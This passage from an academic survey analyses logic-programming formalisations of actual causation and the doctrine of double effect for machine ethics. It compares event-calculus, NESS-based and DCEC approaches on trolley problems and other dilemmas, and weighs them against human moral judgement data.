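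These rules don't record when each link occurred. Suppose that water leaks whenever a valve is open and a pump is running. A visitor opens the valve, water leaks and a nurse closes the valve. An hour later, with the pump off, a robot opens the valve again. The robot's action makes "valve open" true, and "valve open" was a precondition of the leak, so the third rule makes the leak a consequence of the robot's action, even though the leak came first. This mattered little in 2015, when the agent acted only once, at the start, but it matters for agents that carry out plans, and the 2018 rules add time points.

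### Preventing an event

Agents also deserve credit for harm they avert, and the doctrine of double effect needs an account of this as well. Here there is no chain of actual events to follow, and the 2015 rules can't compare one simulation with another, so Berreby and colleagues define prevention within a single simulation. Event A prevents event B if

1. A terminates a fluent that B needs, or that an earlier event in a chain leading to B needs;
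2. all other preconditions of B hold; and
3. B does not occur.

Throwing the switch in the trolley problem meets all three conditions. It removes the train from the first section of the main track, and the train would otherwise have continued, section by section, to the five workmen. The second condition holds because the workmen are standing on the track, which is the crash's other precondition, and the third holds because the crash doesn't occur. Without the second condition, an agent that stopped a car on an empty road would count as having prevented a crash. The third excludes cases in which the harm happens in another way.

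In the published output for this case, the switch and the train's next run both occur at time 0, which mistakenly puts the train on both tracks at time 1. The train apparently misses the five only because its run along the side track then takes priority.

The second condition has a more serious problem. Berreby and colleagues write that it guarantees that B would have happened without A, but it covers only the preconditions of B itself. The valve and pump example shows this if we add a patient who slips if she is walking and the floor is wet. A robot closes the valve while the pump is off, which removes a precondition of the leak. The leak would have made the floor wet, and the patient is walking but doesn't slip, so according to the rules the robot has prevented her from slipping. But with the pump off, there would have been no leak anyway. The rules even imply that the robot did not prevent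 the leak, because the leak's other precondition was missing.

### Causing, enabling and omitting

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, extend the model to plans and to other people's choices. Suppose John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat harms Sam. Under the 2015 rules, the harm is simply a consequence of John's tip, because Pat's attack needs the information and the rules treat a choice like any other link in the chain. The 2018 rules distinguish four relations:

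| | The later event is automatic | The later event is someone's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event makes a precondition true | causes | enables |
| The earlier event removes a precondition | prevents | excludes |

John enables Pat's action, and Pat causes the harm. If John had locked Pat in a room, he would have excluded both the attack and Pat's decision not to attack, so Pat couldn't have taken credit for restraint.

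Causing carries over along a chain, whereas enabling does not, so the rules establish no relation between John's tip and Sam's injury. Legal philosophers disagree about whether there should be one. Michael Moore, like H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, denies that someone who merely enables another person's wrong has caused it, while John Gardner counts complicity as a way of causing it. The modeller can adopt Gardner's view by adding a single rule, here without its time points:

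```
causes(E,U) :- enables(E,A), causes(A,U).
```

Enabling an outcome can matter morally even if the outcome never occurs. Someone who knowingly gives an alcoholic a cocktail is still to blame if the alcoholic doesn't drink it, and someone who donates to a medical charity still deserves praise if the charity fails to hand out the medicine.

Choices include omissions, and Berreby and colleagues tie each omission to one action that was possible at the time. A bystander who watches a child drown therefore commits many omissions, such as not swimming out and not throwing a rope. This lets them avoid "negative events", which philosophers find problematic. An omission doesn't change the world, but for causal purposes it has the opposite effects to the omitted action. Omitting to turn off a light, for example, makes it true that the light is still on. If the robot at the lift shaft doesn't warn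 the visitor, its omission makes it true that she is still walking. Her walking is a precondition of her fall, so the robot has caused the fall.

The program handles the timing of omissions awkwardly. To keep the same omission from recurring at every time point, it makes an action impossible at the time point after the agent omits it. The printed rule lifts this restriction one step later, so an idle agent omits the action at every second time point. The restriction also means that if the robot omits the warning at time 0, it can't warn the visitor at time 1, when a warning would still save her. Shorter time steps would reduce this problem but not remove it.

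### Four tests on alternative scenarios

The four relations do not account for the surrounding circumstances. Helping a terminally ill patient to die can involve the same causal chain as murder, but people usually judge it less harshly. Berreby and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the patient would have died anyway. They therefore run four tests on each relation between a choice and an outcome.

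The tests compare scenarios with the same actions up to the moment of the choice A. Let Σ₊ be the set of these scenarios that include A, Σ₋ the set of those that don't, and Ω the set of scenarios in which the outcome occurs. Let σ′ be the member of Σ₋ in which the agent reverses A and everyone otherwise acts as before, as far as they still can.

| Test | Passed if | In words | Effect on responsibility |
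|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | σ′ ∉ Ω | reversing the choice alone removes the outcome | tends to raise it |
| Cruciality | Σ₋ ∩ Ω = ∅ | the outcome can't occur without the choice | tends to raise it |
| Extrinsic necessity | Σ₋ ⊆ Ω | the outcome is unavoidable without the choice | tends to lower it |
| Elicited necessity | Σ₊ ⊆ Ω | the outcome is unavoidable once the agent has made the choice | tends to raise it |

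For outcomes that the choice prevents or excludes, the tests instead check that the outcome is absent. Since σ′ belongs to Σ₋, a crucial choice always passes the counterfactual test, and a choice always fails it if the outcome is extrinsically necessary. Therefore, only four of the eight combinations of results on the first three tests are possible.

A cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen, makes a fire unavoidable. If the next baker was due to turn the oven off but failed to show up, the fire was avoidable, and the cook is less responsible. A driver who hits someone crossing a motorway is less liable if the next car would certainly have hit them. But we still condemn a member of the mob who kills on orders, even though he can also say that somebody else would have done it. Testing whether a harm was avoidable, or would have happened anyway,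 only indicates whether responsibility is greater or smaller, and Berreby and colleagues give no formula for combining the tests.

The two necessity tests are often more informative together than alone. If the outcome was avoidable before the choice and unavoidable after it, the agent has imposed it. This matches a definition of "active causal responsibility" by Emiliano Lorini and colleagues, which Berreby and colleagues reproduce in one rule. In the stranger reverse case, the outcome was unavoidable unless the agent made the choice. A surgeon who attempts a risky operation on a dying patient is in this position, and if the patient dies because of the operation, the surgeon caused the death by trying to prevent it.

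### The car wreck

Berreby and colleagues illustrate the method with a man called Paul, who comes across a driver injured in a car wreck. He gives first aid at time 1, takes the driver to safety at time 2 and calls for help at time 3, and the driver recovers fully. Without first aid, the driver dies. Paul can move the driver only after giving first aid, and he can call only after doing both. If he doesn't call, the driver recovers only partly, but muscle rehabilitation then becomes possible and leads to a full recovery.

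The program reverses each of the original choices in turn, then each new choice that becomes available as a result, and continues until there are none left. This produces a tree of scenarios:

| Scenario | Branches from | Choices | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | (actual course) | aid, safety, call | yes |
| s1 | s0 | no aid | no, the driver dies |
| s2 | s0 | aid, no safety | no |
| s3 | s0 | aid, safety, no call, no rehabilitation | no, only partial |
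| s35 | s3 | aid, safety, no call, rehabilitation | yes |

The digits in a scenario's name are the times of the reversed choices, so s35 reverses the call at time 3 and the omission of rehabilitation at time 5. Four yes-or-no choices could combine in 16 ways, but only five scenarios are possible because most of the choices are available only after certain others. The number of scenarios can grow very quickly in longer plans.

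Paul's call led to the driver's full recovery. Reversing only the call gives s3, in which the driver doesn't recover fully, so the call passes the counterfactual test. Only s3 and s35 share Paul's first two actions but lack the call. The driver recovers fully in s35 but not in s3, so the call wasn't crucial, and the recovery wasn't extrinsically necessary. Only s0 includes the call, and the driver recovers fully there, so the call passes the test of elicited necessity.

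The result is different for first aid, provided the modeller makes it a precondition of the recovery itself. Otherwise, first aid only enables the next action, and the program has no relation to test. First aid is crucial because the driver dies in s1, the only scenario without it. But it doesn't make a full recovery unavoidable, because s2 and s3 include first aid and don't end in one.

The counterfactual test assumes that nobody in s3 performs an action that has only just become possible. Paul's call therefore passes even if the driver would certainly have gone to rehabilitation. The same assumption affects the Suzy and Billy example. If the modeller treats Billy's throw as an automatic event that occurs whenever Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters without her, and her throw fails the test. If his throw is a choice, the program assumes he doesn't make it, and her throw passes. Under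 both descriptions, her throw causes the shattering but isn't crucial. The test also identifies the false prevention in the valve example, because the patient doesn't slip even if the robot leaves the valve open.

Berreby and colleagues' tree allows only one choice per time point and has no test for pre-emption or over-determination, although they expect both to affect responsibility. Two agents who each secure the same outcome might share responsibility for it, but one agent who secures it twice shouldn't benefit from doing so. Berreby and colleagues leave sets of choices, groups of agents and uncertainty for later work, and they handle intention only implicitly.

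### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Sarmiento and colleagues address over-determination and simultaneous events with a definition of causation that they first proposed in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Decision Making Contexts*. They later added a logic program with proofs. The definition formalises the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, something was a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the river example, any two factories form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to that set, so all three are causes.

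Wright separates this factual question from two others that a court must answer: whether the conduct was wrongful, and whether other causes reduce or remove liability. Sarmiento and colleagues also want an account of causation independent of such policy choices.

Their action language resembles the event calculus of Berreby and colleagues, and several events can occur at once unless one has priority over another. Let S(t) be the set of fluents and negated fluents that are true at time t, and eff(e) the effects of event e. An event e at time t is a direct cause of f being true at a later time u if

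$$f\in \mathit{eff}(e),\qquad f\notin S(t),\qquad f\in S(t')\ \text{ for all } t' \text{ with } t<t'\le u$$

For an event e to be a direct cause of f at time u, e must have f as an effect, f must have been false when e occurred, and f must have stayed true from then until u. If the outcome is a conjunction, its direct causes include those of each part. If it is a disjunction, each true alternative supplies a sufficient set, and the direct causes of all these alternatives are included. When a direct cause is an automatic event, the search continues with the causes of whatever triggered it. The search stops at the initial state or at an action, because an action is an agent's choice.

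Their main example has two automated factories beside a lake that supplies a village with water. One makes loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicine. Waste from the medicine factory normally passes through a treatment plant, but the plant is broken. Waste reaches the lake under the condition

$$speaker\_waste \,\vee\, (medicine\_waste \wedge plant\_broken)$$

and either factory's waste is enough to put the lake over the limit that the village waterworks can handle. If both factories start production at time 0, there is waste at time 1, the lake is over the limit at time 2, and the village has no water at time 3. Both alternatives in the condition were true, so the causes are both production decisions and the broken plant. Now suppose the medicine factory starts one step later. Its waste still reaches the lake, but the lake is already over the limit, so the condition f ∉ S(t) fails and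 the chain breaks. Only the loudspeaker factory caused the shortage. The but-for test clears both factories in both versions.

Bourgne applies the same language to the example of Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle at time 0. A hit is an automatic event that needs a thrown rock and an intact bottle, and Suzy's hit has priority. Billy's rock therefore never hits, and only Suzy's throw is a cause. Without the priority, both rocks would hit at once and both throws would be causes. The modeller has to supply the priority, but it is a physical fact about whose rock arrives first, not a moral label.

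Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program is sound, meaning that every cause it derives meets the definition, and complete, meaning that it derives every cause that does. They give one theorem each for direct causes, causes further back and causes of events. The theorems require outcomes in a standard form, a disjunction of conjunctions with no redundant alternatives. The proofs are useful because the earlier rules contained slips, but they don't establish whether the definition matches what people or courts mean by a cause.

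### Rival definitions

*Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2018) counts as causes the action that achieved an effect and later actions that protected it from threats. Sarmiento and colleagues compare this definition with their own from 2022, using an electric circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. A person strapped to electrodes gets a shock when a power source and at least one of three parallel switches are on. The first switch is on at the start. At time 0, one agent turns it off while another turns on the second. At time 1, two more agents turn on the third switch and the power. By the 2022 definition, the causes of the shock at time 2 are turning on the second switch, the third switch and the power. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, Batusov and Soutchanski's definition would also count the first switch's initial "on"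 position as a cause, although that switch was off by the time any current flowed.

Sarmiento and colleagues considered excluding the third switch as a cause because the second was already on. They decided that acting later may reduce an agent's responsibility, but that its action is still a cause.

Liu and Belle object that Batusov and Soutchanski don't define causes counterfactually, and offer a counterfactual definition. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2025), in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, criticise accounts based on theories of action for assuming that actions come one after another, though the 2022 definition doesn't assume this. They model each time step as a round in which all agents move at once, and look for minimal sets of moves that suffice for the outcome. In their version of the bottle story, Suzy needs two throws to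 break the bottle and Billy needs one, and Billy's throw coincides with her second. Their method gives a separate chain for each child, and each chain begins with picking up the stones, because a child must hold a stone to throw it. The search in the 2022 program would stop at the throws.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the but-for test and the two main definitions to cases from this section.

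| Is this a cause of the outcome? | But-for test | Berreby and colleagues, 2018 | Sarmiento and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, with Billy standing by | no | yes | yes |
| One of two simultaneous discharges, each sufficient | no | yes | yes |
| A rock that hits the bottle after it has broken | no | yes, unless a hit requires an intact bottle | no |
| Opening a valve that a nurse closes and a visitor reopens before any leak | no | yes | no |
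| The robot's failure to warn the visitor | yes | yes | no |
| John's tip to Pat | yes, if Pat couldn't have found Sam otherwise | no, it enables Pat's action | no |

The valve case shows a plain mistake in the 2018 rules, which check that the leak came after the first opening but not that the valve stayed open in between. Adding the third condition of the 2022 definition would correct this.

The late rock and the missing warning are harder to handle correctly together than separately. The 2018 rules count an event as a cause even if its effect was already true. This wrongly makes the late rock a cause, but it also allows omissions to be causes, since an omission never changes anything. The 2022 definition requires a change, so the causes of the visitor's fall lead back to her walking at the start and don't include the robot. This is a serious gap for a care robot, since standing by is one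 of the main ways it could do wrong. Sarmiento and colleagues acknowledge that failing to avert a harm matters ethically, and they plan to add the relation "prevents". Another solution would be to require a change from actions but not from omissions.

The two definitions treat John's tip differently mainly in vocabulary, though only the 2018 one records that he helped. The definition by Karimian and colleagues counts anything that made a later action possible as a cause, so the tip would be a cause of Sam's injury if Pat needed it.

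Berreby and colleagues cite psychological studies, including one by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) on blame within groups, to support the claim that responsibility comes in degrees and depends on context. They also cite research on the role of counterfactual thinking in moral judgement. These findings are a reason to supplement a yes-or-no relation with tests like cruciality, but they don't favour one column of the table over another. Neither Berreby and colleagues nor Sarmiento and colleagues report testing their verdicts on people.

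Sarmiento and colleagues rely on intuition when they reject the but-for test, because it implies that neither factory caused the shortage, which readers will find absurd. But when intuition suggests that the agent at the third switch was not a cause, they say it confuses causation with responsibility. An experiment could check whether people draw this distinction by giving two groups the same cases and asking one whether the agent caused the outcome and the other how responsible the agent is. If the order of the switches affected only the second group's answers, that would support their explanation. If the first group said that the robot's silence caused the fall, the 2022 definition would be too narrow as an account of what people mean by a cause. This kind of evidence would help less with the dispute between Moore and Gardner, because that dispute also concerns whom the law should hold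 liable.

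## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The causal record is enough to check one condition of the doctrine of double effect, that the bad effect isn't the means to the good one. The doctrine also concerns the agent's intentions, which the record doesn't include. In their 2015 program, Berreby and colleagues infer intentions from the causal chain, on the assumption that an agent intends whatever it uses as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intentions separately, with DCEC's operator I. Both versions permit flipping the switch in the trolley problem and forbid pushing the person, but they differ on other cases.

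### Inferring intention from causes

In the 2015 program, an event is bad if it ends a fluent that represents a right, such as being alive, and good if it makes such a fluent true. Four rules cover both harm as a means and intended harm. In simplified notation:

```
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A,E1), consequence(E1,E2), bad(E1),  good(E2).
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2),    bad(E1),  bad(E2).
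impermissible(A) :- prevents(A,E1),    prevents(E1,E2),    good(E1), bad(E2).
impermissible(A) :- prevents(A,E1),    consequence(E1,E2), good(E1), good(E2).
```

There are four rules because an agent can do harm by causing something bad or preventing something good, and can do good by causing something good or preventing something bad. But the last two rules can never apply, because they require an action to prevent E1 and also require E1 to lead to or prevent something else, which it can do only if it occurs. The program therefore fails to detect harm done by preventing something good. If a robot sabotages a patient's recovery so that her ward keeps its extra nurses, none of these rules forbids it.

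Proportionality has a rule of its own, in which an event's weight is the number of people involved:

```
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A,E1), consequence(A,E2), bad(E1), good(E2),
                    weight(E1,N1), weight(E2,N2), N1 > N2.
```

Berreby and colleagues mention, but don't print, three variants that cover the combinations with prevention. All of them compare single events, not totals. If an action prevents one crash that would have killed five people, it passes even if it causes three separate crashes that kill two people each, because two is less than five.

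The program puts the switch and the bridge in the same scene. The five workmen are on section 4 of the main track, the walker is on section 3 of the side track, and the agent can push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track.

| Time | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent sends the train onto the side track | the agent pushes the onlooker onto the main track; the train runs to section 1 |
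| 1 | the train runs to side section 1 | the train runs to section 2 |
| 2 | the train runs to side section 2 | the train hits the onlooker, kills him and stops |
| 3 | the train runs to side section 3 | |
| 4 | the train hits the walker, kills him and stops | |
| What prevents the crash with the five | the switch | the crash with the onlooker |

In the switch case, the bad event comes at the end of the chain and prevents nothing, so no means rule applies. The action also passes the proportionality test, because it causes a crash with one person and prevents a crash with five. In the push case, the action leads to a bad event, the crash with the onlooker, which prevents another bad event. The second means rule covers this pattern, so the push is impermissible.

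A choice rule makes the agent perform exactly one of the two actions at time 0, so doing nothing is not an option. An integrity constraint discards any answer set with an impermissible action, which leaves only the answer set with the switch. Berreby and colleagues note that the switch becomes impermissible if the groups on the two tracks change places. The push is still impermissible in that case, so the program has no answer set, even though an agent in that situation could leave the switch alone.

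### A separate operator for intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version evaluates an action α that an agent performs at time t. It uses a utility μ(f, y) for each fluent f at each time y, a threshold γ, and a horizon H, the last time at which consequences count.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| F1 | the action isn't forbidden |
| F2 | the net utility of its effects up to H is greater than γ |
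| F3a | the agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 would still hold without the other good effects |
| F3b | nobody can prove from the available information that the agent intends a bad effect |
| F4 | no bad effect is a means to a good effect |

A fifth condition, F5, would require the agent to prefer not being in the situation at all. It is left out because it needs reasoning about what the agent would do elsewhere. Under F3a, an agent can't justify a harm by benefits it wasn't aiming at, which is a sensible safeguard that the 2015 program lacks.

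The printed formula for F1 has one negation too many. It requires that nobody can prove the action *not* to be forbidden, so an action that is provably allowed would fail. F2 is the formula

$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

where α_I contains the fluents that the action initiates and α_T those that it terminates.

In both simulated scenarios, a trolley moves along track 1 at one position per time step towards two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switch scenario, the agent can divert the trolley from position 3 to the start of track 2, and a third person, P3, is at position 3 of that track. In the push scenario, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of track 1. Each dead person has a utility of −1 at each time point, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

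Read literally, F2 would forbid the switch. P1 and P2 are still alive when the agent acts, so the action doesn't terminate anyone's death, but it does lead to P3's. The simulations ran both with and without each action, which suggests that an avoided death counts as a terminated one. On that reading, with a horizon of 10 and each person dead from the moment the trolley arrives, the switch gives P1 seven fewer time points of death, P2 six fewer and P3 five more, for a total of +8. The push spares P1 and P2 the same amount but gives P3 eight more, for a total of +5, so both actions pass. Oddly, the switch would also pass if P1 were alone on the main track. It would only replace his death at time 4 with P3's at time 6, but counting time points would give it a score of 7 − 5 = +2.

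The agent's intentions come from a duty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state in the program that the agent ought to save P1 and P2, because experimenters give their subjects the same task. The rule that derives intentions from duties then gives the agent the intention that neither P1 nor P2 die. Strictly, the duty doesn't fit DCEC's syntax, which allows only duties to perform or not perform an action.

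Each simulation of the events took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. The theorem prover, ShadowProver, confirmed F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios in a total of 0.57 seconds. The scenarios differed only on F4, which the switch passed after 0.49 seconds and the push failed after 0.055 seconds.

So the intention operator did not separate the two cases. The agent that pushes P3 passes F3b because the program includes its intention to save the other two but no intention concerning P3. None of DCEC's printed rules implies that an agent who intends an end also intends the means. The push still fails, but for the same kind of reason as in the 2015 program, which has no intention operator.

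The operator does make a difference when an agent welcomes a harm that it doesn't need. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. The cars have the same utility function and options, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Both cars hit the dog, and their traces are identical. The 2015 rules give the same verdict for both cars, whereas F3b forbids the second car's action.

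This may not be the better verdict. If the second car is forbidden to hit the dog, it can only hit the human, which is worse. The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have raised this kind of objection to the doctrine of double effect itself, arguing that a bad intention is a reason to criticise the agent but doesn't change which action is right. Anyone who accepts the objection can drop F3b when choosing an action and keep it for judging the car.

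An agent that represents intentions separately also needs a source for them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that utilities don't imply intentions, since most people place a high utility on winning a million dollars but, knowing how unlikely it is, don't intend to win it. A planner's goal can serve as its intention, but a system that only maximises a reward would need goal states as well. They consider the check impossible for a system whose inner workings are hidden, because asking it what it intends means trusting its answer.

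### The "means" operator

F4 depends on a new operator, ▷, for one effect being a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain it in words: a harm is a mere side effect if we can remove the entities involved in it and still get the good effect, and otherwise it is a means. To make this exact, let Γ be everything the program states about the case, and ⊙(f) the names that occur in the fluent f. Then

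$$\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))=\{\psi\in\Gamma \mid \psi \text{ contains no name in } \odot(f)\}$$

is what remains of Γ after we delete every statement that mentions those entities. For a harm f that holds at t₁ and a good effect g that holds at a later time t₂, the printed test is

$$\Gamma-\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))\;\vdash\;\neg Holds(g,t_2)$$

This doesn't match the explanation. Since ⊗ has already deleted the statements about the victim, subtracting the result from Γ leaves *only* the statements about the victim. In the push scenario, the trolley would vanish and P3 would stay. The test that fits the explanation is

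$$\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))\;\vdash\;\neg Holds(g,t_2)$$

In the push scenario, f is P3's death. Deleting every statement about P3 also deletes the push, so the trolley continues and kills P1 at time 4 and P2 at time 5. Their survival depended on P3, so his death counts as a means. In the switch scenario, the statement that the agent throws the switch doesn't mention P3, so it stays. The trolley still changes tracks, and P1 and P2 survive.

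Removing the whole person avoids what philosophers call the problem of closeness. The onlooker's body, not his death, stops the train, so the agent could claim to have intended only that the train hit something heavy. The 2015 program rules out this excuse because a single event both kills the onlooker and stops the train. But a modeller could split that event into an impact that stops the train and a death that follows. If only death violates a right, the push then becomes permissible, because the impact isn't bad and the death prevents nothing.

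The table below applies these tests to the six trolley cases that Pereira and Saptawijaya modelled in 2007. The column for most people follows their summary of findings published by the legal scholar John Mikhail. The last two columns apply the 2015 rules, first treating everything that happens on impact as one event and then treating each death as a separate event.

| Case: the agent... | Most people | Removing the man | 2015 rules, one event | 2015 rules, separate death |
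|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander: diverts the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Footbridge: pushes a heavy man in front of the trolley | no | no | no | yes |
| Loop: diverts it onto a side track that leads back to the five, where a heavy man slows it down | no | no | no | yes |
| Man in front: as in the loop, but a heavy object behind the man slows it down | yes | yes | no | yes |
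| Drop man: throws a switch that drops a heavy man in front of it | no | no | no | yes |
| Collapsing bridge: throws a switch that brings down a footbridge, with a man on it, in front of it | yes | yes | no | yes |

Removing the man gives the majority's verdict in all six cases, while neither way of dividing events does so under the 2015 rules. A modeller can get all six right by putting the man's impact and death in one event and the falling bridge or the heavy object in another, but this amounts to asking in advance whether the man's body or something else causes the outcome.

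The removal test also misclassifies some harms. Suppose a visitor is blocking a doorway and a robot knocks her over to get medicine to a patient. Her fall clears the way, so it is a means. But the way would also have been clear if she hadn't been there, so the test classifies her fall as a side effect. Saptawijaya and Pereira instead ask whether the good effect would have been missing if the harm hadn't occurred, which correctly classifies her fall as a means. But their test is vulnerable to the problem of closeness, because the trolley would also have stopped if the man on the footbridge had survived the impact.

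Another problem arises when the harm and the benefit fall on the same person. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when two effects involve a common object, giving the example of a bat and a window. The consequences are more serious in medicine. Suppose a care robot's tablet makes a patient comfortable and drowsy. Deleting every statement about her also deletes the statement that she took the tablet. In a version of the calculus that treats whatever it can't derive as false, she is then not comfortable, so her drowsiness counts as a means to her comfort and the robot may not give her the tablet. If the modeller instead describes the benefit as the end of her pain, deleting the statements about her also removes the pain, so the benefit still holds and the tablet is permissible.

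The 2015 rules can also forbid the tablet, but for an unrelated reason. To simplify other rules, Berreby and colleagues made every event a consequence of itself. If freedom from pain and alertness are both rights, absorbing the tablet is both a good event and a bad one, so the rules count it as a bad means to its own good effect. Requiring E1 and E2 to be different events would fix this. The removal test is harder to fix, and giving painkillers with harmful side effects is among the most common applications of the doctrine.

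### The loop case and triple effect

In the loop case, the side track leads back to the main track, so the trolley would still reach the five if the man weren't there. Both implementations forbid diverting the trolley because the crash with the man prevents the crash with the five. According to Michael Otsuka, whom Pereira and Saptawijaya cite, most moral philosophers think diverting it is permissible.

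The philosopher Frances Kamm defends this view with the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* it will occur. The agent throws the switch to get the trolley away from the five. This creates a new problem, because the trolley will come back unless it hits the man. The agent wouldn't throw the switch unless the trolley were going to hit him, so the harm is more than a foreseen side effect, but the agent doesn't aim to hit him.

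Kamm distinguishes the original case from a variant in which the loop is empty, and the agent diverts the trolley and then shoves a man onto the loop. The only purpose of the shove is to have the trolley hit him, so the agent acts in order to bring about the harm. Pereira and Saptawijaya model both versions in one program, which makes the shove available only if the loop is empty and the agent has thrown the switch. The program labels the outcome `standing_hitting` if the man was already there and `placing_hitting` if the agent put him there. For triple effect, they define intentional killing as any outcome labelled `placing_hitting`. The program permits the switch in the original case and forbids the shove, as Kamm does, but only because the labels already contain her distinction.

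Berreby and colleagues left triple effect for future work and expected it to require better ways of expressing intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their version already subsumes it. This is true in one direction, because an action that passes all their conditions also passes a doctrine that forbids only intended harm. To permit the loop, however, they would have to drop F4. The push fails only F4, so dropping it would also permit the push, which Kamm's doctrine forbids. They would need a rule implying that the pusher intends the harm and the person at the switch doesn't.

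The causal record may come closer to such a rule than either paper suggests. Under the 2015 rules, throwing the switch in the loop case itself prevents the crash with the five, because it takes the train off the section leading to them. A push doesn't remove anything the train needs to reach them. A modeller could therefore permit harm as a means whenever the action also removes the original threat in another way. This would permit throwing the switch in the loop case and forbid the push, the dropped man and the shove onto the empty loop. It relies on a broad notion of prevention, since the loop would have brought the train back to the five if the man hadn't been there. It also can't identify an agent who throws the switch because he wants the man on the loop dead, so the modeller would have to record that intention separately.

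### Reluctance

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left out condition F5, which also concerns the agent's state of mind. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) adds it to DCEC in two parts. The agent must desire to be in a different situation, in which at least one available action is neither forbidden nor harmful. It must also believe that in such a situation it wouldn't perform the action that the doctrine now permits.

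The second part needs a formal account of "if it were". The paper defines the counterfactual φ ↪ ψ, "if φ were true, ψ would be true", as provable from Γ if φ contradicts itself or if

$$\exists\,\Gamma'\subseteq\Gamma:\quad \Gamma'\cup\{\varphi\}\text{ is consistent, and }\;\Gamma'\cup\{\varphi\}\vdash\psi$$

We remove enough of what we know, Γ, for the rest to be consistent with φ, then add φ and derive what follows. In the worst case, the prover has to search every subset of Γ. No general procedure can establish that a set of first-order formulas is consistent, so the implementation searches for a contradiction up to a time limit and assumes consistency if it finds none. It derived the desire in about 0.8 seconds and the belief in 8.4 seconds.

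The definition makes conflicting conclusions provable because it requires only one suitable subset. For example, if Ann is in ward 1 and Bea is in ward 2, we can prove that Bea would be in ward 1 if they shared a ward by keeping only Ann's location, or that she would be in ward 2 by keeping only Bea's. Similarly, an agent that believes it is about to throw the switch can keep only that belief and conclude that it would also throw the switch in a harmless situation. The condition requires the opposite conclusion, which is also provable.

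The derivation also provides little information about any particular agent. It assumes, as common knowledge, that agents perform only actions that aren't forbidden and choose a harmless one when they can. The reluctance follows from this assumption, so the program would derive it even for the car that enjoys killing dogs. The paper calls its account of the desire a "mere first formulation".

### Agreement with human judgements

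The papers on both implementations cite human judgements as support. In *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented many people online with dilemmas that offered a choice between action and inaction, with lives saved and lost either way. The pattern of answers was consistent with the doctrine of double effect and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. The set contained 19 trolley problems, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated versions of two of them.

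Pushing a man and throwing a switch differ in physical contact as well as in whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, investigated three principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Contact alone could explain why people reject the push. The dropped man and the collapsing bridge are a better pair, because the agent throws a switch in both and only the role of the man's body differs. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's summary, most people forbid the first and permit the second, as double effect predicts.

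Participants in the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues rated harmful actions and omissions in 32 scenarios, presented in varying order in two blocks, each with 15 test scenarios and one control. Their average age was 37, 58% were men, 88% had English as their main language, and a quarter had some formal education in moral philosophy. When asked to justify their judgements, they generally appealed to action and physical contact, but not to the difference between means and side effects.

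This weakens one of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's reasons for automating the doctrine. They expect that autonomous systems will have to decide dilemmas as people do and justify their decisions. A proof that the push fails F4 supports the majority's verdict, but with a reason most people don't give. As Cushman and Greene (2011) point out, people can judge in line with a philosophical principle without being aware of it, so matching their verdicts doesn't show that the program reaches them the same way.

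Cushman and Young (2011) argue that the difference between means and side effects influences people's moral judgements because they see harm as more intentional when it is a means. This supports Berreby and colleagues' shortcut as a description of how people think, but not as an ethical principle. Cushman and Young trace the pattern to general psychological mechanisms for attributing causes and intentions, which aren't specifically moral. A critic of double effect could reply that people's verdicts reflect how they explain behaviour, and that a death used as a means is no worse than any other.

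Researchers report conflicting data on the loop case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, citing Hauser and colleagues, write that empirical studies find throwing the switch permissible, while Pereira and Saptawijaya list it as impermissible in their table. Both reduce many people's answers to one word, which hides how divided those people were. When a large minority disagrees, matching the majority is weak support for a verdict, and it doesn't help decide whether ordinary people or the philosophers who accept throwing the switch are right.

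Agreement on a handful of cases is also easy to achieve. Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program matched the majority judgement in all six of its test cases by using hand-written labels for intentional killing. A more demanding test would fix the general rules first and then collect judgements on new cases, such as the blocked doorway, where the rival definitions of a means lead to different answers. Berreby and colleagues planned something similar, in which the program would generate new trolley dilemmas.

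The agents in these experiments were mostly human, but the program may run on a robot. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) gave people a double-effect dilemma in which either a human or a robot had to decide, and asked them to judge what the agent did. People applied different norms to the two, so a program that reproduces their verdicts on human agents may still do something they would condemn in a robot.

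## Uncertain consequences

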